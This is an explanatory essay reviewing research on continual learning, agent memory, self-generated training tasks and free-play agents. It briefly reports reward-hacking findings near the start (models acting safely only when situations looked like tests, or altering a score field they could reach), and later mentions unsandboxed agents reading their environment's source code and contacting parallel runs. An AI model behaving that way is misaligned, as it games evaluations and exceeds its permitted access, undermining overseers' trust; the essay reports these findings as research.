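Varied training ought to make a model more general, but reward-seeking is itself a general strategy. A trick for one kind of programming task works only there, while asking "what does the grader want?" may help everywhere. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model, and a simpler calculation shows the main idea. Suppose training has a fixed budget, spread evenly over $N$ environments. In each of them a local trick starts with probability $p$, and one general strategy starts with probability $q$ everywhere. While both are rare, rewards strengthen each in proportion to how often the model uses it. The general strategy benefits from the whole budget, and each local trick from only $1/N$ of it. The general strategy therefore grows faster if

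$$q > \frac{p}{N}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad N > \frac{p}{q}$$

If the model tries the local trick once in 100 attempts and the general strategy once in 10,000, the general strategy pulls ahead once there are more than 100 environments. Similarly, in the toy model from *Physics of RL*, more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking.

The calculation is approximate, because the general strategy won't work exactly equally well everywhere, and learning it in one place won't fully strengthen it in all the others. The calculation also applies to good general strategies, such as checking one's work or running an experiment before relying on a guess. A generalist agent needs varied training to learn these, so reducing the variety is an unattractive way to prevent reward-seeking.

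A rising score doesn't show which strategy is becoming more common during training. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, or changing a score field they could access. Their ordinary scores sometimes stayed the same or improved as they did so, and some of the shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

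Desirable habits can generalise too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic situations and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered. But a model that had learned to please graders might also do well on those tests. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what graders reward. Doing the same with a model trained for beneficial behaviour would help to show whether its good behaviour depends on being graded.

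## What remains after the interaction ends

Companies usually finish this kind of training before they release a model. After that, whatever an agent learns is lost when the session ends unless the harness saves it or someone trains the weights on it. Saving it is easy, but it is harder to make sure that a later session uses it, that it helps with other tasks, and that it is worth the resources it takes.

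### Lessons that agents write for themselves

The simplest memory is a complete record of past attempts, but such a record is long, and most of it has nothing to do with the next task. Many systems therefore condense the attempts into short lessons. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes one of them, which works roughly like this:

1. The agent attempts a task, for example on a shopping website, and receives feedback on the result.
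2. The system condenses the attempt into general strategies, using failures as well as successes.
3. It stores the strategies outside the model.
4. When a new task arrives, it retrieves the strategies that look relevant and puts them into the model's context.

The developers report that this consistently improved performance and reduced redundant exploration. Memory also combined well with several attempts at each task. The stored strategies guided the attempts toward promising approaches, and the differences between attempts gave the system better material for lessons. A second team, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), confirmed that the memory helps in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. When they removed the lessons from ReasoningBank, its success rate fell on all four groups of web tasks they tried.

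ACE, the system from *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), keeps a playbook of lessons. After attempting each task, it reflects on what happened and edits the playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later system that also lets an agent improve the procedure for writing the lessons. This system reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts. Lessons from a strong model were less useful when a weaker model used them, but the loss was smaller with the newer system.

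### Whether agents use what the lessons say

A memory can raise an agent's scores even when the agent doesn't follow the memory's content. Zhao and colleagues tested this by damaging the memories of four agent systems and watching whether the agents' behaviour changed. They shuffled the steps in complete records of past attempts, or replaced the records with blanks or records of unrelated tasks. They also altered key details in the condensed lessons, or replaced the lessons with irrelevant ones or meaningless symbols such as "%$#&".

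Agents usually performed much worse when their complete records were damaged, but damage to the lessons had little effect. The pattern held for larger models and for some of the strongest models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The result for ReasoningBank is the strangest, because that system gives the agent lessons but no complete records. The agent did about as well with meaningless symbols as with real lessons, although ignoring the symbols should have left it doing as badly as an agent with no lessons. Most of the benefit in these tests therefore can't have come from the content of the lessons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence or style of a block of text may itself help, but they don't establish how.

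Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents make so little use of lessons. First, many lessons are vague or don't fit the situation. In tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them, some lessons had drawn the agent away from what the user wanted. Others had led it to expect a page layout that wasn't there, or to stop before checking its result. The second reason is the model itself. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the lessons had little measurable influence on the output, and the current attempt had the most. Third, some tasks don't require experience. On one set of factual questions, an agent scored 62% with its memory intact and between 63% and 65% after each kind of damage to that memory.

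Condensed lessons can work if they are specific and something enforces them. In the three-key grids, removing the tested rules returned the agent to its original expectations, but the harness had applied those rules for the agent. With ReasoningBank, the model has to work out how general advice applies to the current page.

Instructions learned from one family of tasks can also hurt performance on others, as Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, a study of an agent that repairs code. They stored the instructions by family and retrieved them only for tasks in the same family. With everything else held fixed, this raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger comparison, this memory beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055 and a memory shared by all tasks by 0.063, so the shared memory was slightly worse than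 no updates at all.

### Measuring learning across tasks

A high score on the last task in a series doesn't show that an agent learned from the earlier ones, because it may have been able to do the task all along. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran every agent twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on each problem. If $r_m$ is the average score with memory, $r_0$ the score without it, and $r_{max}$ the highest possible score, the gain is

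$$\frac{r_m - r_0}{r_{max} - r_0}$$

An agent that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

The benchmark has six series of problems, each with a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on the problems. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It earns more if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, somebody reorganises the database and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

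| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its whole history, in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| One long Claude Code conversation, condensed as it grows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Memories extracted automatically (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Its whole history, in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
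| A playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than ACE and notes, but Mem0 did just as well at the same price. ACE's poor result fits the finding that agents make better use of complete records than of summaries.

Much of this learning did not carry over when the environment changed. The researchers measured an agent's gain on the first problem after a change separately from its gain on the problems that followed. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its whole history, gained almost nothing on the first problem, so they had mostly learned how to handle the current version of the environment. Sonnet's notes carried over best, although it adapted more slowly with them. In the database task, agents often persisted in early mistakes even after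 feedback that their answers were wrong. None of the agents learned much in the series of medical studies, which require the agent to disregard misleading correlations.

These series contain only tens of problems each, so the whole history usually fits into the context, unlike the history of a year's work.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) more closely resembles a job, with 120 tasks drawn from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. For example, it might compare two versions of a chip design in the first assignment, diagnose a fault in the second, and write a notice to customers in the fifth. The agent's weights stay fixed, but its notes and skills carry over to later tasks. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments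 and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

These scores don't show how much the best system learned. An agent that learned nothing and passed 75% of the assignments it reached would score almost the same. It would finish 24% of the tasks and pass 46% of all assignments, because each failure also keeps it from reaching the rest of that task's assignments. The best system may still have learned something, since the later assignments are meant to be harder and learning could have offset that. Running the same system without its notes, as Asawa and colleagues did, would show how much its learning helped.

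Other benchmarks from 2026 test learning from a sequence of news events or coding problems. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning research. An agent runs one research project after another, and the benchmark measures how earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it does in later ones.

### Why new training damages old knowledge

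An agent doesn't have to read a lesson that is stored in its weights. But a network uses the same weights for many tasks, and ordinary training changes them to fit the current examples without checking the effect on other tasks. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A network can also fail in the opposite way and gradually lose its ability to learn anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Training begins with random weights, whose variety gives the network many possible features to develop. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that ordinary training uses up this variety. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published a remedy in *Nature* in 2024. Their method, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random weights, and normal training then determines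 which are useful.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure combines this method with the learned step sizes from his Oak design. Oak Lab has not yet demonstrated the combination in a large model.

### Why training on one's own outputs forgets less

Forgetting also depends on where the training examples come from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught small models new tasks either by supervised fine-tuning, where the model copied correct answers written by someone else, or by reinforcement learning, where it practised on its own answers. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept much more of their older ability. This held for mathematics, chemistry questions, tool use and a simulated robot arm.

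This happens because reinforcement learning finds right answers close to what the model already does, and a task usually has many right answers. For example, methods A and B might both solve a problem, while method C does not.

| | Before training | After practice on its own answers | After copying a teacher who uses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 40% | 79.2% | 1% |
| B (right) | 10% | 19.8% | 98% |
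| C (wrong) | 50% | 1% | 1% |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time. But practice made A and B more likely in the same proportion, while copying almost eliminated a method that worked. The researchers measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model $\pi_0$ and the new model $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

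where $y$ ranges over the possible answers to problem $x$. In the example it is 1.6 after practice and 3.2 after copying.

This divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot about old ones. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a toy experiment with images of digits and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much worse predictor.

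Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible for the reduced forgetting. In the toy experiment, they identified the correct answers closest to the original model and trained a copy on them by ordinary imitation. It forgot even less than the model trained by reinforcement learning. Penalties for wrong answers made little difference, since a model trained only on its own successes did about as well. This is convenient for an agent, which produces such examples as it works, provided something can tell which attempts succeeded. The result also fits the experiment on household tasks, where RWML damaged a model's general knowledge much less than next-token prediction did.

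The language models had only 3 billion parameters, and each experiment taught one new task. Nobody yet knows whether the rule holds for frontier models, or over hundreds of tasks learned in sequence. Staying close to the old model also limits what an agent can learn. It can practise a better way of doing something it already does occasionally, but it will hardly ever produce a new client's name by chance, so facts like that have to come from an outside source.

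### A model that writes its own training data

Training a model on a new document works surprisingly badly. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on short encyclopedia passages and then asked questions with the passage removed. It answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% before training. Their system, SEAL, teaches the model to rewrite the passage into something it can learn from:

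1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of implications. This is its "self-edit".
2. A copy of the model trains on the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers keep the self-edits whose copies did best, and train the original model to write more like them.

| Training material for a single passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The passage | 33.5% |
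| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% |
| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% |

The model learned to write slightly better study notes for itself than a much larger model wrote for it. The skill carried over when it studied 200 passages together, where it scored 43.8%. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, and 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20% before it practised choosing. That test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because the model could solve them with the right training.

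SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. When the model studied one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined, although they didn't collapse. Learning to write self-edits is also slow, because testing each one means training and examining a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage, would take four to six hours if the tests ran one at a time. People must also supply the passages and, while the model is learning to write self-edits, questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself.

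### A model that edits its own weights

SEAL still relies on ordinary training to change the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had a model edit its weights directly. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a programming session in which it could read and overwrite its weights. The model could test an edit by running itself on the same problems with and without the edit, but it could not use gradient descent.

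The model found that it was failing many problems because it didn't stop generating text. On one, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the token limit. Its best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in all layers of a certain type. Fewer answers then reached the token limit, and accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

Fan and colleagues ran eight such sessions with a final check on reserved problems. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. They report that its accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but every session began from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The later improvement therefore came from a better attempt at the same repair rather than from building on earlier edits.

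In another test, the researchers overwrote part of a copy of the model with noise, after which it solved nothing. The intact model found the damaged matrix by looking for abnormally large values, limited them, and brought the copy back to 33%, against 58.5% for the original. Its change to that matrix alone would have restored 55%, so the model had also damaged healthy parts.

Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 could not do this. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the 4-billion version broke itself repeatedly before withdrawing its changes. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

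It is impressive that a model can diagnose a fault in its own network and correct it in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The correction lasts, and later answers need no extra computation. But the model only corrected a bad habit and stored nothing about an environment. The new problems were also of the same kind as the ones it had practised on, so the gain is weak evidence about other tasks. An agent that wanted to remember how a client's database works would not know which of its 27 billion parameters to change.

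### Products that learn from their users

The clearest deployed example is still Cursor, which Javed believes uses its customers' pooled data to update both its autocomplete model and its coding model, Composer. The company, rather than the models or any single user, therefore decides what the models learn from and when.

Pooling users' examples limits forgetting, but a programmer who wants to teach the model a private convention then has to compete with everyone else. Javed, for example, would like to teach his own copy regardless of what other users want. That would require a way to train the model on one person's examples without making it forget what it learned before.

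### Files or weights

Sequoia's interviewer proposed that the weights hold the skills everyone needs and the context hold whatever is specific to one user. If contexts became long enough and files good enough, nobody would have to update the weights after release. Sutton objects that training a language model's weights involved forming a vast number of new concepts, and he doesn't want that to happen only once.

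The evidence favours storing facts as text rather than in weights. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that their model could understand when they were in its context, but even after the best self-edit, the model got more than half of the questions wrong without the passages. People can also read a text file and delete a mistake, which is much harder to do with weights.

Whether a model can keep a new concept after the interaction ends depends on what counts as new. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for the mechanics of unfamiliar games while its weights stayed fixed. A model can write any concept to a file in the same way if it can define the concept in terms it already understands. If a new concept has to be a new feature inside the network, then by definition a model with fixed weights can't form a lasting one, and what matters is which tasks need such features.

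Some probably do. Javed mentions elite athletes, who have private terms for very specific movements and sometimes no words for them at all. SIMA 2 offers some support, because its underlying model learned to steer a character from training but not from prompts. (Prompts might have worked better with a long record of the model's own play.)

An agent also has to reread its notes every time it uses them. If it starts each session with 20,000 tokens of notes, it reads 20 million tokens over 1,000 sessions, and it may still ignore them. Notes are a reasonable way to store a fact the agent needs occasionally, but a poor way to store a skill it uses with every action.

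Javed's prediction that continual learning requires a new network, trained from scratch, remains open. SEAL put new facts into an existing model, but the model's recall of earlier ones got worse. Shenfeld's models kept their old skills while learning one new task, and Qwen3.5 improved itself but could not build on the improvement. To refute Javed, an existing model would have to learn new facts and skills, keep the old ones, and build on its own improvements over a long series of tasks. Continual Learning Bench would be a good place to try this, since Asawa and colleagues have so far tested only methods that store text and hope that others will add methods that update weights. The series would have to be too long to fit in the agent's context, because otherwise keeping the whole history there may again work best.

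## Choosing goals and deciding what to explore

In most of these experiments, people decided what the agent should practise. SIMA 2 was a partial exception, since a copy of Gemini proposed some of its tasks. Children learn without being given a list of tasks, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer of the French research institute Inria, Cédric Colas of Inria and MIT, and their colleagues want machines to do the same. They call a learner autotelic if it makes up its own goals and pursues them for their own sake. They think open-ended learning depends on choosing those goals well, because there are always far more possible goals than a learner has time to try.

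### Practising what is improving

Their rule is to practise the goals on which the learner is currently getting better. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, a paper whose authors include Oudeyer and Colas, write $P_t(g)$ for the probability that the agent reaches goal $g$ after $t$ episodes of training. Ideally the agent would know how much the next $k$ episodes of practice will help. It can't measure that in advance, so it uses the recent change in its success rate, called learning progress:

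$$LP(g) = P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)$$

Suppose an agent in the grid with the key and the lever has three goals. A fifth of the time it picks one at random, and otherwise it picks each goal with probability proportional to its learning progress on that goal.

| Goal | Earlier success | Present success | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 98% | 98% | 0 | 1 in 15 |
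| Walk through the wall | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 in 15 |
| Open the bolted door | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 13 in 15 |

Once the agent's success rate on the door levels off, its learning progress there falls to zero too, and it moves on. Gaven and colleagues use the absolute value of the change in success rate, so the agent also practices skills it is losing.

Choosing goals by learning progress should, in principle, stop an agent from repeatedly practising a goal that depends on a coin toss. Under the simpler rule of practising goals of medium difficulty, the agent would keep choosing that goal, because it succeeds half the time however long it practises. In practice, an agent that uses learning progress has to estimate its success rates. If it compares 20 attempts with the next 20, its success rate on the coin-toss goal will appear to have changed by about 13 percentage points on average.

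The random choices also matter because a goal the agent has never reached shows no progress, just like an impossible one. Without random choices, the agent would never start on such a goal. This is Patel's problem of starting rates, applied to goals.

### Language models that set the tasks

The best-known early attempt to have a language model choose an agent's goals is the Minecraft agent in *Voyager* (2023). GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's surroundings and inventory, wrote a program to carry it out, and checked the result. If the program failed, GPT-4 tried again using its own criticism. The agent saved programs that worked in a skill library for reuse in later tasks, without any change to GPT-4's weights.

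Liu and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Position* that Voyager did better than agents following an expert-designed curriculum. But GPT-4, which chose Voyager's tasks, had learned a great deal about Minecraft from the internet and was prompted to collect resources from wood up to diamond, according to *VoyagerVision* (2025). It could therefore order tasks sensibly without measuring what the agent was learning. In a game nobody had written about, it would have had to use the agent's own results to find out which tasks were within reach.

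MAGELLAN does learn this from the agent's results. Its environment, Little-Zoo, is a text world in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants, and raises herbivores and carnivores. The main experiment has 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to grow plants first. Dividing the 500,000 training episodes evenly would give each goal only 20 attempts, far too few to track each success rate separately.

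MAGELLAN therefore predicts success rates for goals it has barely tried:

1. The agent, a language model with 248 million weights, attempts a goal, and reinforcement learning updates it.
2. A second copy of the same model reads the goal and learns to predict whether the agent will succeed.
3. MAGELLAN compares this copy's present prediction with the prediction from an older set of its weights. The difference is the estimated learning progress.
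4. The agent chooses its next goal in proportion to these estimates, with some random choices.

The copy learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, so one attempt at growing a lion also changes its prediction for growing a tiger. Its predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points for goals the agent had never practised, compared with 53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

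MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without help from experts. A method that received the categories from experts, with all the impossible goals in their own group, learned faster because it picked rare goals more often when choosing at random. For example, goals about carnivores make up 0.1% of the list, so a random pick from the whole list finds one about once in 1,000 tries, compared with once in five when the method first picks one of the five groups at random.

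The agent here selects goals but doesn't invent any, so it is autotelic in only half of the sense that Oudeyer and Colas intend.

### Models that write their own exercises

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, first tries out a set of tools, such as ones for changing orders in an online shop. It then writes an instruction, a program that checks whether the task was completed, one example solution and three failed attempts. A filter keeps the task only if the program accepts the solution and rejects the failed attempts. The same model then attempts the tasks, and training reinforces its successes.

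With 800 such tasks, the model's average success rate on existing tests in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method that lacked the checking programs reached 12.9%. More than half of the gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16% to 45%, while flight booking improved only from 2.5% to 4.2%.

The filter catches tasks that contradict themselves, but not the model's misunderstandings. If the model has the shop's refund rule wrong, its solution may pass its own checker even though both are wrong. The model still improved on tests written by other people, which shows that enough of its checkers were sound. This is further evidence against Kambhampati's expectation that a model needs a reliable outside judge, although an ordinary code interpreter did run the checks.

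The model that wrote the tasks did not itself improve, so its tasks didn't become harder as the agent got better. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to propose tasks and to solve them. Each task concerns a short program, its input and its output. The model sees two of the three and has to work out the other, except that when the program is missing it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs and a description. If the model solves a proposed task in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the proposal earns

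$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, one that it solves half the time earns 0.5, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing.

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but it measures how difficult a task is now rather than how much the model improves. Suppose a program scrambles a large number and returns the remainder after division by eight. A model that can't follow the scrambling will guess correctly about one time in eight, so it could keep earning high rewards for proposing such tasks without learning anything. A reward based on learning progress would soon stop favoring them.

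The training still improved a coding model with 7 billion weights, raising its average score from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics, which it had not practised, and from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming. The only example it started from was a program that returns its input unchanged. The model's overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage, because pretraining had already taught the model to program. The same method helped a larger model more, adding 13.2 points to a coding model with 14 billion weights and 5.7 points to one with 3 billion.

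| System | What the model decides | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | The next task, and whether it succeeded | The emphasis on collecting resources, the learning loop, the game's commands |
| MAGELLAN | Which goal on a list to practise | The list, the test of success, the rule of following learning progress |
| Self-Challenging Agents | The task and its checking program | The tools, the format of a task, the filter |
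| Absolute Zero | The task, which it learns to make hard but solvable | The reward, the three kinds of task, Python as judge |

An agent that can redefine success can make progress on any goal by lowering the standard, which is a good reason to keep at least the test of success outside its control.

### Agents with nothing to do

Researchers have also given agents no task at all. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they could do what they wanted, and ran each three times for ten cycles. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent designed a variant of an algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a simulation it couldn't run, and found four bugs by reading the code. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy about its own nature in all three runs, while the other three models varied more.

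The consistency is less striking because Szeider set most of the models to choose the most likely token almost every time. The agents also had little to discover, since they had only a memory and an operator to talk to. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and makes no claim about self-awareness.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a folder of files and told it to set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect numbers, all of which are common exercises in training data. It often repeated a task because it had not recorded doing it. It explored the folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often kept reading the same files.

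A much more capable agent in a richer world did better. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen copies of a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each ran for 30 hours. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's context, so only its files carried over. The agents built towers, climbed, arranged cubes into pictures, bowled with the rock, and ran experiments. One agent checked its record of 50 juggling cycles, found that the "catches" had been too quick to be real, threw out the record and tried again under stricter rules.

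Cloos and colleagues then set four tasks and compared these agents with thirteen newcomers that had the same model but no notes. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, while the newcomers got 3.5. When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, but only two of the newcomers did. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, so to build more, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes.

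Editing the notes confirmed that they carried this knowledge. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed about the same. Another agent had learned that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Without that note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point. Written lessons evidently can work when they describe a specific technique the agent has tried, although ReasoningBank's agents had done about as well with meaningless symbols as with their lessons.

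This is the best evidence so far that an agent can learn useful things about a new environment without a task. But the newcomers had no practice, so the comparison can't show that free play teaches agents more than they would learn from 30 hours of instructed exploration. The researchers also edited the notes of only three selected agents. What agents do in free play depends heavily on the model. Those built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files.

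Some of the play was also poor practice, judged by learning progress. One agent spent its last 15 hours laying out a different ground pattern each hour, and another did little else for 25 sessions in a row. They probably learned very little from making new pictures with the same twelve cubes.

Agents that explore freely can also go beyond what their designers intended. In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read the island's source code, and others found parallel runs and began interacting with them.

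### Trying the other levers

An agent with a good goal can still fail if it settles too soon on the first method that works. The standard test is a bandit problem, like the five-armed gambling machine described earlier. The agent has to divide its pulls between the arm that has paid best so far and arms it knows less about. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested language models on such problems in *Can large language models explore in-context?* and found that the models did not explore reliably.

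Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined why Google's Gemma 2 models explore too little. In a bandit task with ten arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried only four arms on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. The models did most of this exploring in the first ten pulls, then kept returning to the best arm they had found. If the untried arms are as good as the others on average, the larger models never tried the best arm in about a third of the games.

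A well-known method called UCB (upper confidence bound) avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version, it picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the arm's average reward, $n_a$ the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ the number of pulls so far. After 22 pulls, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 20 pulls scores 1.16, and one that has averaged 0.5 over two pulls scores 2.26, so UCB tries the less familiar arm again.

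The largest Gemma model could write out this method and apply it. Its calculations identified the correct arm 87% of the time, yet it chose the best arm it had already tried more often than the arm it had calculated to be best (58% against 21%). The smallest model instead tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, even when that action earned little reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of learning by imitation.

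Reinforcement learning repaired some of this. After 30,000 updates the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the arms. An extra reward for untried arms during training raised its coverage further, from about 50% to 70%. The most effective change was simply to make the models try every arm once at the start, after which the largest model played almost as well as UCB. It could evidently use the information well but didn't go and get it. (Trying everything once is easy with ten arms and hopeless for an agent that can type any command.)

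These models were small even in 2025, and the newest ones explore much better. GPT-6 Astra finished the levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people, which it probably couldn't have done if it had stuck with the first thing that worked. But a strong model can still give up too early, as one of the island agents did. It measured a jump at about two centimetres, recorded under "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and left itself a note not to waste time on the hills. The other twelve agents learned to combine a jump with a move and got onto the platforms, while this one never reached one in 30 hours.

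If a language model agent records a bad measurement as a fact, every later session starts from that error, whereas an agent that forgets the measurement when the session ends will at least repeat the experiment. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm eventually retests a neglected option, because its bonus for that option keeps growing.

### Whose goals are they?

Sutton complained that a language model has no goal concerning anything its actions can change. Building a tower of cubes is such a goal, but it is unclear whether the goal belongs to the agent, since a person wrote the prompt that made the model produce goals.

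Liu and van der Schaar argue that people start every agent, so what matters is who makes the decisions during learning. By that standard, Voyager chose its own tasks but not its learning method, which stayed the same. Nachkov and colleagues are more sceptical. They think an agent's implementation and prompt always limit its goals, which at most *appear* to be its own choice.

The origin of a goal can't settle whether it is the agent's own, because people also get most of their goals from parents, schools and friends. It is more useful to look for at least two things that an agent with its own goals would do differently.

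One question is whether the agents' goals depend on the prompt. The island agents had a file describing them as curious and easily bored, which might have been enough to make a model act that way. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. These agents still had some direction, from an automatic message telling them to keep doing whatever they wanted and from instructions in the memory files to record techniques and hypotheses. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that the curious persona wasn't responsible for the range of activities. Qwen3-4B's habits, by contrast, changed with the wording of its prompt.

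It also matters whether the goals respond to what happens to the agent. A model that recites typical tasks will propose a prime-number checker even if it has just written one. An agent that manages its own learning should drop a goal that turns out to be impossible and return to one that it starts to fail at. MAGELLAN's agent does this because people built the rule in. The island agents had no such rule, but they sometimes built on their results, for example by trying again to reach the highest point after finding that they could stand on the rock.

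The thirteen agents started out identical but developed quite different habits, which might reflect their experiences or just chance. Swapping their notes halfway through would help show which. For example, the agent that favored climbing could receive the files of the one that had given up on jumping. If it then began laying out pictures on the ground, its goals would have come from its recorded history. If it soon went back to the hills, they would have come mostly from the model.
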